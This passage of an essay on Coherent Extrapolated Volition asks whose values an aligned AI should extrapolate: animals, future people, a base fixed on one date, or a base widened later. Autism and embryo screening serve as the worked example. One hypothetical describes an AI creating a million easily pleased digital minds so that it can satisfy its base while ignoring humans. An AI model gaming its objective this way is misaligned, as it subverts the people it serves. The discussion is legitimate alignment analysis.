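Numbers are a more serious problem. One critic estimated that there are 20 quadrillion ants, or about 2.5 million for every human. The AI could give an ant's wishes less weight because ants may feel nothing, and because their interests are weak if they do feel something. But even if an ant's wishes counted for only a millionth as much as a person's, the ants together would outweigh humanity by 2.5 to 1.

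Moret does not conclude that anyone should carry out his proposal. People who preferred ordinary CEV might resist it so strongly that animals ended up worse off. An attempt that narrowly failed could also turn out worse than one with a more limited aim, for example if an AI created vast numbers of digital minds because it valued them but failed to recognise what made them suffer.

This base would probably be the most favourable to novel profiles. A squirrel that understood the question of which minds should exist would already be unlike any mind alive, though the AI would only need to model such a squirrel, not create one. Moret cites philosophers who think we should raise real animals to something like human intelligence, and extrapolated squirrels might agree with them. Their views on autism are harder to guess. If most animals were indifferent, they would, like the silent dead, make it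 harder for CEV to ban or protect the autistic profile.

### Future people

Future people will live with the result for longest, and there may be vastly more of them than of us. Yudkowsky speaks of trillions of lives or more. But he thinks at least some of the important decisions rightly belong to the people alive now, who will create or become the minds that come later.

Counting future people's values raises a logical problem as well as one of fairness, because the AI's choice determines which people will exist. Suppose it compares a future full of minds that can follow ten conversations at once with one that has no such minds. The inhabitants of each future would like their own world and choose it, so asking future people cannot settle which one to bring about. Yudkowsky noticed a related problem in 2004. CEV has to predict what people will regret, but its output changes the future it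 is predicting, and he was still looking for an order of calculation that would avoid an endless loop.

Moret describes how a simple version could go badly wrong if it required the AI to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted. The AI could create enormous numbers of digital minds that were very easy to please. If it added a million minds to the original 1,000 people, and each new mind wanted only for a certain lamp to stay on, the AI could satisfy 99.9% of the base by keeping the lamp on, whatever happened to the humans.

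He therefore proposes that the AI should always follow the volitions of the beings who exist at the time, and add new beings to the base once they exist. The present members would know this when deciding whom to create, so they would presumably refuse to create a million lamp-lovers who would then outvote them.

That removes the circularity and would protect new minds very well once they existed, but it could make people less willing to create new kinds of minds. Under Moret's rule, every copy of a digital mind would be in the base, so the copies could take control as Shulman and Bostrom feared. In the 1,000-person example, 400 people had a mild fear of the novel profile. If 100 of them became firmly opposed after learning that the new minds would share control of the AI, the weight against the profile would rise from 80 to 160, and the margin against it from 30 to 110.

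Another option is to include the people who would have been born if nobody had built the AI. The AI would then not be choosing whose values count, but that imagined future might be a poor guide, because parents in it might already have selected against autism until none was left. Arbital raises a similar worry about asking what civilisation would think in a thousand years, because by then people might have accidentally reduced themselves to permanent bliss while trying to alter their brains.

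### A base fixed on one date

Even who belongs to "everyone alive" depends on when the AI identifies them. One forum contributor was alarmed that the same AI might do something quite different with the universe if its designers switched it on in a decade when most of humanity was Finnish.

Embryo screening could have this effect on autism. Suppose the 100 firm supporters of autism are 10 autistic people and 90 others who love an autistic relative or friend. The designers wait a generation, during which most parents who have the choice avoid having an autistic child. The next 1,000 people include 2 who are autistic and 18 who are close to an autistic person. If there are still 600 mild, muddled opponents, the margin changes from 40 in favour to 40 against. CEV then bans the profile it would have protected a generation earlier, even though nobody has made a new argument against autism and none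 of the parents was trying to change the result.

A delay would help novel profiles if a few people had already managed to acquire one. In the original example, six more firm supporters were enough to lift the ban, and six early volunteers who were happy with their new minds could be those supporters.

Yudkowsky would hope that idealisation makes the date CEV is run much less important. Arbital's test for CEV is whether even the ancient Greeks could have run it safely. If they had given an AI their values directly, they would have asked for glorious deaths in battle, but CEV is supposed to discover what they would have wanted with more knowledge and thought. A procedure that could correct the Greeks' values should be able to correct for one generation of screening. People who had never met anyone autistic would learn from the AI what autistic people were like, and this might make some of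 them firm supporters. But even knowing everything about other people's autistic brothers is different from having one, and nobody can say how much of the lost support this knowledge would replace.

The designers could draw up the list before screening became common. People born later would then have no say, even though they would be alive when the AI acted. Announcing the date in advance would also give every group that cared about the outcome a reason to have more children before then.

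### Could people widen the base later?

Yudkowsky would let the people in the first extrapolation base decide whether to include chimpanzees in the next round. Anyone else left out could also be added, but only if the people in the base wanted to include them. If those people don't care about chimpanzees, they would leave them out, which is the risk that worries Moret. They could also make the base smaller, as in Yudkowsky's case where 80% of people disenfranchise the other 20%.

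Widening the base could be difficult even if many people favoured it. If admitting chimpanzees counts as making something happen, the example's thresholds require a margin of 300. One hundred firm supporters and 100 mild, unmuddled opponents would produce a margin of only 80. Yudkowsky later doubted that the first round should use such thresholds, but removing them could also make it easier for a majority to shrink the base.

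Arbital admits that the promise of later correction would also justify starting with only the contributors, who could add everyone else later if they would want that on reflection. The case for starting with all living humans therefore rests on their need to cooperate. That is a strong practical reason to include people who could otherwise sabotage the project, but not a reason to include beings who couldn't. Arbital defends including infants and remote tribes partly by appealing to ordinary decency, and Moret can fairly ask why that decency should apply only to humans.

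The initial choice of whose values to extrapolate may also have a lasting effect. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting points might lead to different final arrangements, each acceptable by its own standards. He does not much mind, as long as the final arrangement is good to live under. The difference between two such arrangements could matter a great deal to people who want autism to continue or who want it to end.

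How much harm a delay does depends on who is waiting. The dead lose nothing if the AI keeps whatever records exist. A farm chicken that lives for six weeks will die before the next round, so a later decision cannot help it if the first one leaves the farms as they are. Autistic people now alive are already in the base, but if autistic births stop, no later decision can admit the people who were never born, and a wider electorate would contain fewer and fewer people who missed them. If CEV bans a novel profile in the first round, only people who want it but don't have it can argue for it in the second.

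Yudkowsky prefers that the AI take reversible steps. If it did so until people had decided whose values to extrapolate, it would delay both large-scale selection and the creation of new kinds of minds, so a wider group could still make a real choice about them. But parents who wanted to use screening would have to wait, and some children born in the meantime would have the most painful forms of autism.
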